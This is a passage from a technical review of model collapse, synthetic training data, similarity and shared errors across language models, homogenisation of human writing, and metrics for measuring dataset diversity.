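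This is consistent with the 5% floor, because in their model the original data become a vanishing fraction of the training data. Ferbach and colleagues kept that fraction constant. When two-thirds of each CIFAR-10 training set was real, the ten classes stayed roughly equal while the judge's average score still rose. Selection can therefore improve quality without destroying variety, provided enough original data remains. Real data is less effective against a deliberately hostile judge. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data did not prevent the damage.

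### How real development differs

Most of these experiments repeat the same task with the same rule and add no outside data. Developers usually add new prompts, check answers where they can, and pay for new human work. They also pass data from one model to the next only a few times before changing the process. DeepSeek, for example, used output from R1-Zero to help train R1, then used output from R1 to train smaller models, and people rewrote some of the early traces.

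Each of these inputs protects variety in a different way. New prompts widen the range of problems, some of which may require method C, but they can't bring back a method the model no longer uses at all. New human demonstrations can reintroduce such a method if the writers know it.

Checking answers is a form of selection. Suppose method A gives correct answers 90% of the time, B 80% and C 45%. A developer who keeps every correct trace and discards the rest reduces C's share from 10% to about 5.5% in one round. Much of this loss may be desirable, since C is often wrong, but C might be the only method that works on certain hard problems. Keeping at least one correct trace for each problem would preserve C on those problems.

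Repeatedly training on earlier models' output can fail even when a reliable check selects the examples. Ng and Dodgson (2026) found this in *Success Can Still Fail*, using an AI agent that deletes unneeded files. An attempt succeeded if the agent removed at least 5% of the disposable files, left protected files alone and kept the system usable. In each round, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model afresh on successful attempts from up to three recent rounds, plus 500 fixed examples.

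With ordinary SFT, all three runs stopped between rounds 6 and 8 because the models succeeded too rarely to supply data for another round. The best method combined dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which gives less weight to improbable tokens, with a penalty for departing from the base model. It completed all ten rounds in every run and reached an average success rate of 92.3%.

The data was still useful after the failures. After six rounds of DFT without the penalty, the models succeeded 22.2% of the time, but new models trained on the same data with the better method succeeded 66.8% of the time. Ng and Dodgson measured success and not the variety of successful strategies, so a loop with a high success rate could still be losing variety.

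Training on synthetic data also doesn't always create a loop. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. It concludes that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as the data come only from stable sources. Ordinary distillation from a fixed teacher resembles this case. The student inherits the teacher's gaps, but they don't compound unless the student's output is used to train further models.

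### The case that collapse is not a practical threat

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the strongest argument against the more alarming predictions. They reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, including any increase in average error, error that grows without limit, a loss of all variance and the disappearance of rare data. Researchers have disagreed about whether the same graph showed collapse because some counted any increase in error and others counted only unlimited growth.

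The definitions also help to explain how two results that seem to conflict can both be true. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that error stays bounded when data accumulate. An error can stay bounded without ever falling to the level that real data alone would allow.

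Schaeffer and colleagues mainly argue that the worst results depend on unrealistic conditions, such as developers discarding all existing data after training each model. In practice, synthetic text accumulates alongside human text, datasets grow, and developers filter them better each year. Under these conditions, the researchers expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error.

For the simple setting with methods A, B and C, they also give the expected number of rounds before total collapse by chance as proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing anything. The formula overestimates the number of rounds when there are many possible outcomes. The standard theory of such processes limits the average to about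 twice the number of samples, which is still far more rounds than anyone will ever run.

This is a convincing argument that chance alone won't make large pretrained models useless. It applies less to low-temperature sampling or a biased judge, which can remove a method in a few rounds no matter how large the sample is. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare data and some distinct types of content, though they can't say how much or how quickly. They consider this loss of diversity a real problem that more dramatic warnings have overshadowed.

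Their assessment also concerns pretraining. Demonstration datasets are far smaller, and developers can replace all the traces at once, as the s1K team did, so the replacement experiments are more relevant to demonstrations than to web text. But a new base model trained largely on human writing can restore some of what an earlier dataset lost. To find out which effect is stronger, a developer would have to measure how often rare methods appear in the demonstrations and outputs of several successive models. None of the studies described here did this for commercial models.

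## Similar answers across models and more uniform human writing

A user who finds one model repetitive can try another, and a company that distrusts one model's answers can have a second model check them, but both remedies depend on the models being different. If developers train on output from the same teacher models, as many public reasoning datasets allow, their models may share habits and mistakes. People who write with these models may also start to sound alike.

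### Answers to open-ended questions

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on questions with many good answers, such as requests for a motto or a metaphor. They took 100 such questions from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 responses per question from each model, at a temperature of 1. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were, with identical texts scoring 1.

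For the 25 models in the main results, the average similarity between two models' responses to the same question ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, had an average similarity of 0.81. In 79% of cases, a single model's 50 responses to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled all the models' responses to each question, found the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be one if every model had its own distinctive answer, and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable, since 50 random responses from the pool would come from that many models on average. The models therefore overlap considerably but are far from interchangeable.

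The similarity scores are hard to interpret without a suitable baseline. Random pairs of responses in the original study scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of these pairs answer different questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared responses that answered the same question with different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, so the bottom of the range between models is roughly what distinct ideas would produce. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so the new baseline doesn't explain all of the similarity between models.

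The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, for which the responses appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models and found the river in 90.2% of them and weaving in 3.3%. The responses did concentrate on one idea, but the second cluster was much smaller than it had appeared. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried with newer models, so the example overstates how similar responses usually are.

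Neither study collected human answers to the same questions, so they can't show whether 25 models answer more alike than 25 people would. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and contamination with synthetic text as possible causes of the models' similarity, but they didn't test why the models resemble each other.

### Habits of tool-using agents

Agents are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They can behave alike simply because a task has only one solution. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates required tools from optional ones, counting a tool as required if every model that completed the task used it. To cancel a flight, for example, an agent must call the cancellation tool, but it may also check the booking first.

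They gave 18 models from eight companies 150 simulated customer service tasks and compared each model with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in reasoning mode. Their measure of similar actions averages three scores: agreement on optional tools, similarity in checking and retrying, and similarity in reusing one tool's output in later calls. A language model judge separately rated how similar the wording was, from 1 to 5. The table shows six of the 18 models.

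| Model | Similarity of actions | Agreement on optional tools | Similarity of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 84.3% | 79.1% | 3.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 83.0% | 81.0% | 3.85 |
| Kimi-K2, with reasoning | 82.7% | 82.6% | 3.65 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.3% | 80.4% | 3.42 |
| GPT-5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 2.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 71.5% | 77.5% | 2.87 |

Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, behaved about as much like Claude Sonnet as Anthropic's own Opus did. Kimi-K2 and Sonnet also both answered customers' replies with words like "Excellent!" and "Perfect!", but GPT-5 did not.

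Yang and colleagues interpret the resemblance as a sign of inherited behaviour. This similarity doesn't prove that Moonshot trained on Claude's output, because two companies could also buy similar data or reward similar behaviour. Small differences in the scores also mean little, since Opus scored 83.0% in the main test and 87.2% in a separate test on 50 random tasks.

A controlled experiment provides better evidence that demonstrations can cause such a resemblance. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 of Claude Sonnet's task records. Its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek-R1, which supplied none of the data, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. The student had therefore become more like its teacher, not just more like capable agents in general. The experiment involved only one student and one teacher, but it shows that 200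 demonstrations can be enough to produce this effect.

### Shared mistakes

Models often agree even when they are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines this using two public leaderboards and a set of résumés. On one leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has disclosed a link between them. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors. This may be partly because strong models mainly miss questions with a very tempting wrong answer or a faulty answer key.

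*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and every model got the same 160 wrong. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, eight or nine of them would have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did.

Combining models is less useful when they make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, those that failed picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

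Shared training data isn't the only possible cause, since a tempting wrong option could mislead people in the same way. The practical problem is the same whatever the cause. Suppose one model gets 10% of four-option questions wrong, and a second model checks it by answering the same questions. A mistake slips through if the checker makes the same one:

$$P(\text{missed}) = P(\text{first wrong}) \times P(\text{checker wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}) \times P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

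If the checker also errs 10% of the time, independently of the first model, and picks at random among three wrong answers, it will miss a mistake on 10% × 10% × 1/3, or about 0.3%, of all questions. If it instead fails on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 80% of those cases, it will miss a mistake on 4% of all questions, twelve times as many. The same problem arises when developers use a model to filter demonstrations, because a judge that makes the same errors as the teacher model will leave them in the dataset.

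Shared errors also matter when many institutions use similar models. If five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, all five reject about one good applicant in 3,000. If they use models that make identical errors, all five reject one in five. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an employer that checked only its own decisions would not notice the difference.

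### What happens to human writing

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied more than 880,000 texts to see whether human writing has become more uniform. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the research in 2026. One part of the study follows trends over time, and the others are experiments in which models rewrote existing texts.

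The researchers scored the complexity of the language in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, and tracked how much the scores varied each month. Variance declined in all three sources after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Variance in the abstracts had already been falling, but fell faster after the release.

The researchers also used a detector to estimate how much of the text came from AI. This share helped predict later changes in variance for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for news. The Reddit result is fragile because the prediction uses the previous 20 months, and the data cover only two years after ChatGPT's release. These trends could also have other causes, such as a change in who posts or what they write about.

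The rewriting experiment gives firmer causal evidence. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit texts and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rephrase them or correct their grammar. They report that rewriting reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50%. In the main results, variance fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and source, but rose by about 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts.

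Another experiment used classifiers to predict authors' age group, gender, politics, personality, empathy and moral values from their writing. The average F1 score fell by about 6 points after a language model rewrote the texts. For age group, it dropped from 0.351 to 0.260, just above the 0.244 expected from guessing. The classifiers also labelled authors as older, male, Democratic or less empathetic more often after the rewriting.

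The researchers had trained the classifiers only on the originals, so some of this drop may reflect unfamiliar text rather than lost information. They therefore also checked known links between word use and personal traits. After rewriting, the gap between men's and women's use of negative emotion words shrank by nearly two-thirds. Other links that the study lists as lost hardly changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to make it statistically insignificant.

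In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the 27 who relied on it heavily than among those without access. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30%, for example, would become about 51%. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them.

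The researchers randomised access to the model but not how heavily people used it. People with no firm opinion may have been more likely to let the model write for them, which would also produce more neutral essays. The link between heavy use and neutral essays is therefore a correlation, and doesn't show that the model changed anyone's position.

A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem. They took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's feedback, and compared the students' own revisions with those of three recent models. The students made small changes in various directions, while the models made larger ones that moved the essays in a common direction. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%. Even when asked only to correct grammar, one model reversed a claim that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks.

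This seems to conflict with Sourati and colleagues' finding that rewriting preserved meaning. They based that finding on high similarity between the embeddings of the original and rewritten texts. But a rewrite can reverse an essay's conclusion while keeping nearly all its content, which may barely lower an overall similarity score. The two studies also used different models and kinds of text.

Abdulhai and colleagues also found differences in professional writing. For each of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, they compared a human review with one that a detector had identified as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. The comparison controls for the quality of the papers because both reviews concern the same paper, but it is not an experiment and does not show a trend over time.

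### Where "delve" comes from

Some people attribute the words that models use unusually often to the workers who helped train them. In 2024 the journalist Alex Hern argued in *The Guardian* that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and suggested that African workers had passed it on to ChatGPT in the examples they wrote. If he is right, annotation bias spread from demonstrations to a model and then to its users.

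The available counts of word use don't support this. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, searched a large collection of online news and found that "delve into" was most common in Asian varieties of English, such as those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigerian and Ghanaian English did not rank near the top. However, news may differ from business English, and the collection includes articles from after ChatGPT's release.

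Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overuses and that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts. They found no variety of English in which these words were especially frequent. But their samples had only about a million words for most varieties, and "delve into" appeared less than twice per million words in Ugwuanyi's news data before 2023, so the samples were too small to reliably detect a difference between countries.

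Pretraining data doesn't seem to explain the overuse either. The 21 words were far rarer in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed what ChatGPT trained on. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared a base Llama model with its post-trained version by having both continue the same abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the post-trained model's, while "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. This is good evidence that post-training greatly increased the use of these words.

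To test whether human preferences could explain why post-training makes certain words more common, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people in countries where AI companies often hire raters, 90% of them in Africa. Participants chose between two similar abstracts, one of which contained more of these words. In the responses that remained after the researchers excluded careless ones, participants preferred that version 52.4% of the time.

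Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. Another model they fitted, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. This puts 52.4% only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, so the experiment is weak evidence of any preference. When the wordier version included "nuanced", the word whose use had increased most, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because they had learned to associate the word with AI.

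The study had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so even a clear preference wouldn't have shown that dialect was the cause. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters anywhere might treat certain words as a sign of quality when skimming an unfamiliar text.

The comparison between the Llama models also can't separate the effects of preference tuning and SFT, since the post-trained model had gone through both. Juzek and Ward favour preference tuning as the explanation because they know of no evidence that instruction tuning causes overuse. SFT could also be responsible, since it teaches a model the word frequencies in its data. One could test this by counting the overused words in a public SFT dataset and in a model's output after each stage of training. Juzek and Ward name OLMo as a good candidate for further work.

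Models overuse certain words in other languages as well as in English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) lists "emphasize" as roughly 300 times as common in model-written English news as in human news. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), a verb with a similar meaning was among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. A quirk of one English dialect seems unlikely to explain so broad a pattern, but it could if post-training relies mostly on English and models carry their English preferences into other languages.

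### A possible loop through human writers

If people pick up models' habits, they may pass those habits on to later models, even if developers pay only for human demonstrations. Some crowdworkers already paste in model output, which developers can try to detect. It would be much harder to filter out demonstrations by someone who writes every word but has absorbed a model's style.

A simple calculation shows what would determine the strength of such a loop. Suppose each new model uses a word $g$ times as often as the people whose text it learns from, and people then move a fraction $k$ of the way from their own rate to the model's. In each cycle, the human rate changes from $h_n$ to

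$$h_{n+1} = h_n\,[1 + k(g-1)]$$

If a model uses a word four times as often as people do, and people move 5% of the way towards the model's rate, human use of the word rises by 15% per cycle. The rise stops if people stop imitating the model or developers correct the overuse.

Researchers have measured parts of this loop. Models overuse certain words, and some of these have become more common in published writing. In Ugwuanyi's data, "delve into" rose from no more than 1.69 occurrences per million words before 2023 to 4.68 that year, then fell slightly to 4.38 in 2024. People may avoid a word they have come to dislike. These counts also combine text people wrote themselves with text they copied from a model, so they don't measure $k$.

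Sourati and colleagues expect the loop to make language steadily more uniform, but neither they nor the other studies described here tested whether AI-influenced human writing made a later model less varied. A direct test would compare demonstrations that similar writers produced for the same task before and after they began using chatbots, exclude pasted text, and train otherwise identical models on each set.

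## Measuring the diversity of a dataset

Researchers need to measure how varied demonstrations are to find out whether they are becoming more uniform. The simplest measures count repeated words. Others compare grammar, meaning, or the effect each example would have on a model during training. These measures can rank the same datasets in different orders.

### Words, phrases and grammar

Distinct-n comes from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015), which tried to stop chatbots from replying "I don't know" to almost everything. It divides the number of different n-grams (sequences of $n$ words), $N$, by the total number of n-grams, $C$:

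$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{N}{C}$$

The score falls as a text gets longer, because writers reuse words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, therefore divided $N$ by the number of different words that $C$ random draws would produce on average from a vocabulary of $V$ equally likely words:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

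With a vocabulary of 30,522 words, 10,000 random draws give a distinct-1 score of about 0.85, and 100,000 draws give 0.29. The corrected score is about 1 in both cases. It also agreed better with human judgements of the variety of replies from ten dialogue systems. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on the other.

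The correction is imperfect because writers don't use all words equally often. On Twitter posts, the corrected score still fell with length. The correction also does little for small samples. For 1,000 words and the same vocabulary, it divides by 984 instead of 1,000. Researchers still use it, often on pairs of words, as in *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026). Counting pairs is useful because a passage with a varied vocabulary can still rely on a few stock phrases.

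Compression offers a faster way to detect repetition. Programs such as gzip shrink a file by replacing repeated strings with short references, so repetitive text shrinks more. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, join all the texts in a dataset $D$ and calculate

$$\text{CR}(D) = \frac{\text{size of } D}{\text{compressed size of } D}$$

A high ratio means low diversity. In the researchers' tests, the ratio closely tracked most measures of repeated words, but text length also distorts it. Full news articles scored 2.62, while their first three sentences scored 2.37. When the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, both scored 2.27. Length also hid part of the difference between instruction datasets. OpenAssistant scored 2.89, and Unnatural Instructions, which a language model wrote almost entirely, scored 4.19. After the researchers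 controlled for length, the scores were 2.37 and 6.04.

*SPA* (2026) cuts every text to 100 words to control for length. It treats a low ratio as a sign of repetition, the reverse of the reading above, so readers need to check how each paper defines the ratio. Gzip looks for repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 English words, so with reasoning traces as long as DeepSeek-R1's, it would mostly find repetition within a trace or between neighbouring ones.

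Neither measure notices when two sentences share a structure but few words. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for sequences of four to eight tags that recur across a collection. They call these templates. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both match the template determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. Two scores summarise how common templates are:

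$$\text{template rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i \qquad \text{templates per token} = \frac{\sum_i k_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts, $I_i$ is 1 if text $i$ contains at least one template and 0 otherwise, $k_i$ is the number of templates in it and $w_i$ is its length in words.

Among summaries of film reviews, 98% of GPT-4o's contained a six-tag template, compared with 46% of those written by people. But GPT-4o produced 0.041 templates per token and people produced 0.040, so nearly the whole gap could come from GPT-4o writing longer summaries. On news, however, GPT-4o used twice as many templates per token as people did. The rate also varies by genre, and 83% of human-written summaries of medical evidence contained a template. The method depends on a tagger that makes mistakes, particularly on text in languages other than English, and the study covered only English.

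A high template rate in a model's output doesn't necessarily come from its demonstrations. About three-quarters of the templates in OLMo-7B's output were among the most common tag sequences in a sample of its pretraining data.

### Distance in meaning and the Vendi score

To compare meanings, researchers convert each text into an embedding, $e_i$, and average the distances between all pairs:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

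The average cosine distance between pairs of responses hardly changes once a dataset contains more than a few kinds of text. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 0 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 1 for unrelated ones. A large dataset made up equally of 10 unrelated responses, each repeated many times, has an average distance of about 0.90. With 100 unrelated responses, the average is only 0.99.

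In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) compared a dataset of 10,000 randomly chosen examples with one of the same size that repeated only 100 different examples. Both had an average distance of 0.634, but the model trained on the repeated examples was much worse.

The Vendi score handles duplicates better. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers count the effective number of species in a population. It starts with a matrix $K$ that lists the similarity of every pair of items, with 1 for identical items and 0 for unrelated ones. The score is

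$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$. Each eigenvalue is roughly the share of the dataset that belongs to one independent kind of item, and the eigenvalues add up to 1. A zero eigenvalue contributes nothing to the sum.

Suppose a dataset has three responses, of which two are identical and the third is unrelated to them. Then

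$$\frac{K}{3} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which gives

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{3}\log\tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 1.89$$

The dataset contains the equivalent of 1.89 distinct responses. This is slightly below 2 because one kind of response is more common than the other.

The Vendi score's weakness is that it depends on how one measures similarity. If an embedding model gives the third response a similarity of 0.7 to the other two, the score falls to 1.47, although the responses haven't changed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a similarity of 0.7 isn't unusual for responses that express different ideas. Vendi scores computed with different embedding models are therefore not comparable.

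The ordinary score also isn't very sensitive to rare items. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) introduces a family of scores with an adjustable order, $q$:

$$\text{VS}_q = \left(\sum_i \lambda_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary score. In the earlier example, 60% of traces used method A, 30% used B and 10% used C. If the three methods count as unrelated, and C disappears while A and B keep their relative proportions, the ordinary score falls by 23%, from 2.45 to 1.89. The score with $q = 0.1$ falls by 32%. The score with infinite $q$ depends only on the share of the most common method, and falls by 10%. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend a small $q$ for measuring diversity and an infinite $q$ for finding duplicates.

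### Do diverse datasets train better models?

Developers mainly want to know which dataset will produce the better model. To test whether a diversity measure can predict this, researchers build many datasets that differ in diversity, train a model on each, and compare the datasets' scores with the models' performance.

In an early attempt, *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT tag each prompt in popular fine-tuning datasets with the intentions behind it, such as requesting information or solving a maths problem. They reduced more than 100,000 different tags to about 6,600 by removing rare ones and merging those with similar meanings. They defined a dataset's diversity as the share of these tags it covers, and its complexity as the average number of tags per prompt.

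Datasets that scored higher on both coverage and complexity tended to produce better models, but these existing datasets differed greatly in size, and larger ones naturally covered more tags. Lu and colleagues then selected 6,000 examples for both properties. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model trained on them scored 6.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and beat several models trained on much more data. Because Lu and colleagues selected for both properties at once, the result doesn't show how much diversity contributed.

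The tags were fairly reliable, and GPT-4 judged 96% of a sample of tag assignments to be correct. But filtering out tags that appeared fewer than 20 times removed more than 90% of the tags. Many of these were probably spelling variants, though this filter would also remove tags for unusual kinds of request.

Yang, Nan and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, trained LLaMA-3-8B on each one, and had GPT-4 judge the models' answers on two chat benchmarks. None of the 11 existing measures they tried was fully reliable, so they designed a new one, NovelSum. With their preferred settings it is

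$$\text{NovelSum} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_j}}{\pi_i(j)}\,d(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the embeddings of examples $x_i$ and $x_j$. The rank $\pi_i(j)$ is 1 for the example closest to $x_i$, 2 for the next closest and so on, so near neighbours count most and a duplicate lowers the measured diversity a lot. The factor $\sigma_j$ is larger where the source data is densely packed. It gives more weight to small differences in fields such as maths and code, where a model can still learn different things from examples with similar embeddings.

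Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, took a different approach with G-Vendi, which compares examples by what a model would learn from them. They calculate the gradient of the loss for each example, which shows how training on it would change the parameters of a small model:

$$g_i = \frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i}{\lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i\rVert} \qquad K_{ij} = g_i\cdot g_j$$

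The method compresses each gradient to 1,024 numbers and calculates the Vendi score of the resulting matrix. Two examples count as similar if training on them would change the model's parameters in the same direction, even if they are about different topics.

The test of G-Vendi used examples generated by a Qwen model, 1.5 million each for maths and natural language inference. A small model was trained on each of about 300 subsets of varying diversity. The table shows Spearman correlations between each measure and performance in the two studies. For maths and inference, performance was measured on seven benchmarks unlike the training data.

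| Measure | Chat (LLaMA-3-8B) | Maths (Llama-3.2-1B) | Inference (DeBERTa-v3-large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words divided by all words | −0.16 | – | – |
| Average embedding distance | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Vendi score of embeddings | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| NovelSum | 0.95 | – | – |
| G-Vendi | – | 0.90 | 0.89 |

These correlations are high, and dataset size can't explain them because both studies held the number of examples constant in each comparison. Jung and colleagues also found that a diverse set of 10,000 maths examples often beat a less diverse set of 100,000. On tests similar to the training data, size mattered more and diversity less.

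Results may well be weaker elsewhere. The chat datasets included some with mass duplication and some drawn from Alpaca and Dolly, which may be worse for reasons other than diversity. Yang, Nan and colleagues used five methods to choose examples from the same source. Across those methods, the published averages imply a Pearson correlation (a measure of how closely points follow a straight line) of about 0.8 between NovelSum and performance, which is still substantial but is based on five points.

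NovelSum also depends on its settings. The average of its Pearson and Spearman correlations was 0.97, but fell to 0.76 when the researchers doubled the exponent on the density factor. With the original settings, the average was 0.90 for a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, so the settings carry over to some extent. Other measures were less stable. Facility location, which checks whether every example in the source data has a close match in the selected dataset, fell from 0.77 to 0.08.

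G-Vendi also has limits. Its correlation with maths performance on subsets of 10,000 examples dropped from 0.90 to 0.77 when Jung and colleagues calculated the gradients with a base model instead of an instruction-tuned one. Most of the models they trained were small, and a single model wrote all the data.

### Topics, tags and tokens

Most diversity measures for training data focus on prompts, although the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss trains the model only on responses. *From Macro to Micro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the diversity of prompts and responses separately. It measured macroscopic diversity by the number of topics in a dataset, mesoscopic diversity by the number of tags similar to InsTag's, and microscopic diversity by the number of different tokens that appear 10 to 500 times in the data. This range excludes both common words like "the" and rarities such as names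 and typos.

They started with 117,000 prompts and had one Llama model write a new response to each, to keep quality even. From these they built datasets ranging from the lowest to the highest diversity they could achieve at each level, and trained Llama-2-7B on them. The table shows the estimated change in the model's score between the two extremes. A score of 50 means the model did as well as one trained on 10,000 random examples.

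| What varied | Prompts, 10,000 examples | Responses, 10,000 examples | Prompts, 30,000 examples | Responses, 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics (macroscopic) | +2.4 | +0.7 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| Tags (mesoscopic) | +4.9 | +3.6 | +2.1 | +2.0 |
| Tokens (microscopic) | −5.5 | +5.4 | −1.8 | +10.1 |

More varied tokens helped in responses but did harm in prompts. The benefit in responses persisted when the researchers kept all responses to about 500 tokens, so length alone does not explain it, although longer responses did correlate with better scores (Pearson r = 0.73).

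Each row runs from the lowest to the highest diversity that its own method could reach, so the increases are not equal across rows. The judge was also the Llama model that had written the responses, so it may have favoured models that imitated its vocabulary well. However, the researchers found that it reversed the verdict of their original judge, GPT-4 Turbo, only 8% of the time.

Li, Li and colleagues also tested standard diversity measures on the datasets of 10,000 examples. For responses, the Pearson correlation with performance was 0.58 for the entropy of the token distribution and −0.44 for average embedding distance. For prompts, the strongest correlation was 0.42, for Self-BLEU, which measures how many phrases texts share. A higher Self-BLEU means more overlap, so taken at face value the result suggests that more similar prompts went with better models, although they interpret it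 as support for diverse prompts.

### Why the measures disagree

Average embedding distance correlated positively with performance in two of these studies and negatively for responses in the third. One reason is that how well a measure predicts performance depends on how the datasets came to differ. Yang, Nan and colleagues found that each measure gives higher scores to datasets chosen by its own criterion. Selecting distant examples, for instance, raises the average distance whether or not they are useful. In the experiments by Li, Li and colleagues, some datasets varied in vocabulary and others in topic, so a change in distance could have had several causes.

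Measures of diversity in wording and in meaning can move in opposite directions. "Nine rolls remain" and "The baker still has 9 left" share no words but give the same answer. Karouzos and colleagues found that the wording of Olmo 3's stories became more varied after fine-tuning, while their meaning became less varied.

Embeddings can miss differences in method. Jung and colleagues showed this with two sets of synthetic maths problems. They based one set on 10,000 example problems and 100 personas (short descriptions of imaginary people that influence a problem's setting), and the other on 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. The first set therefore had more varied reasoning, and the second had more varied subjects and phrasing.

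With samples of 10,000, models trained on the set with varied reasoning reached 55% of the performance of a reference model, compared with 38% for the other set. G-Vendi also ranked the varied-reasoning set higher, at 63 to 52, but the Vendi score of the embeddings ranked it lower, at 22 to 24. A developer can therefore raise an embedding-based score by changing surface details, such as replacing bakers with florists, without adding a new kind of problem.

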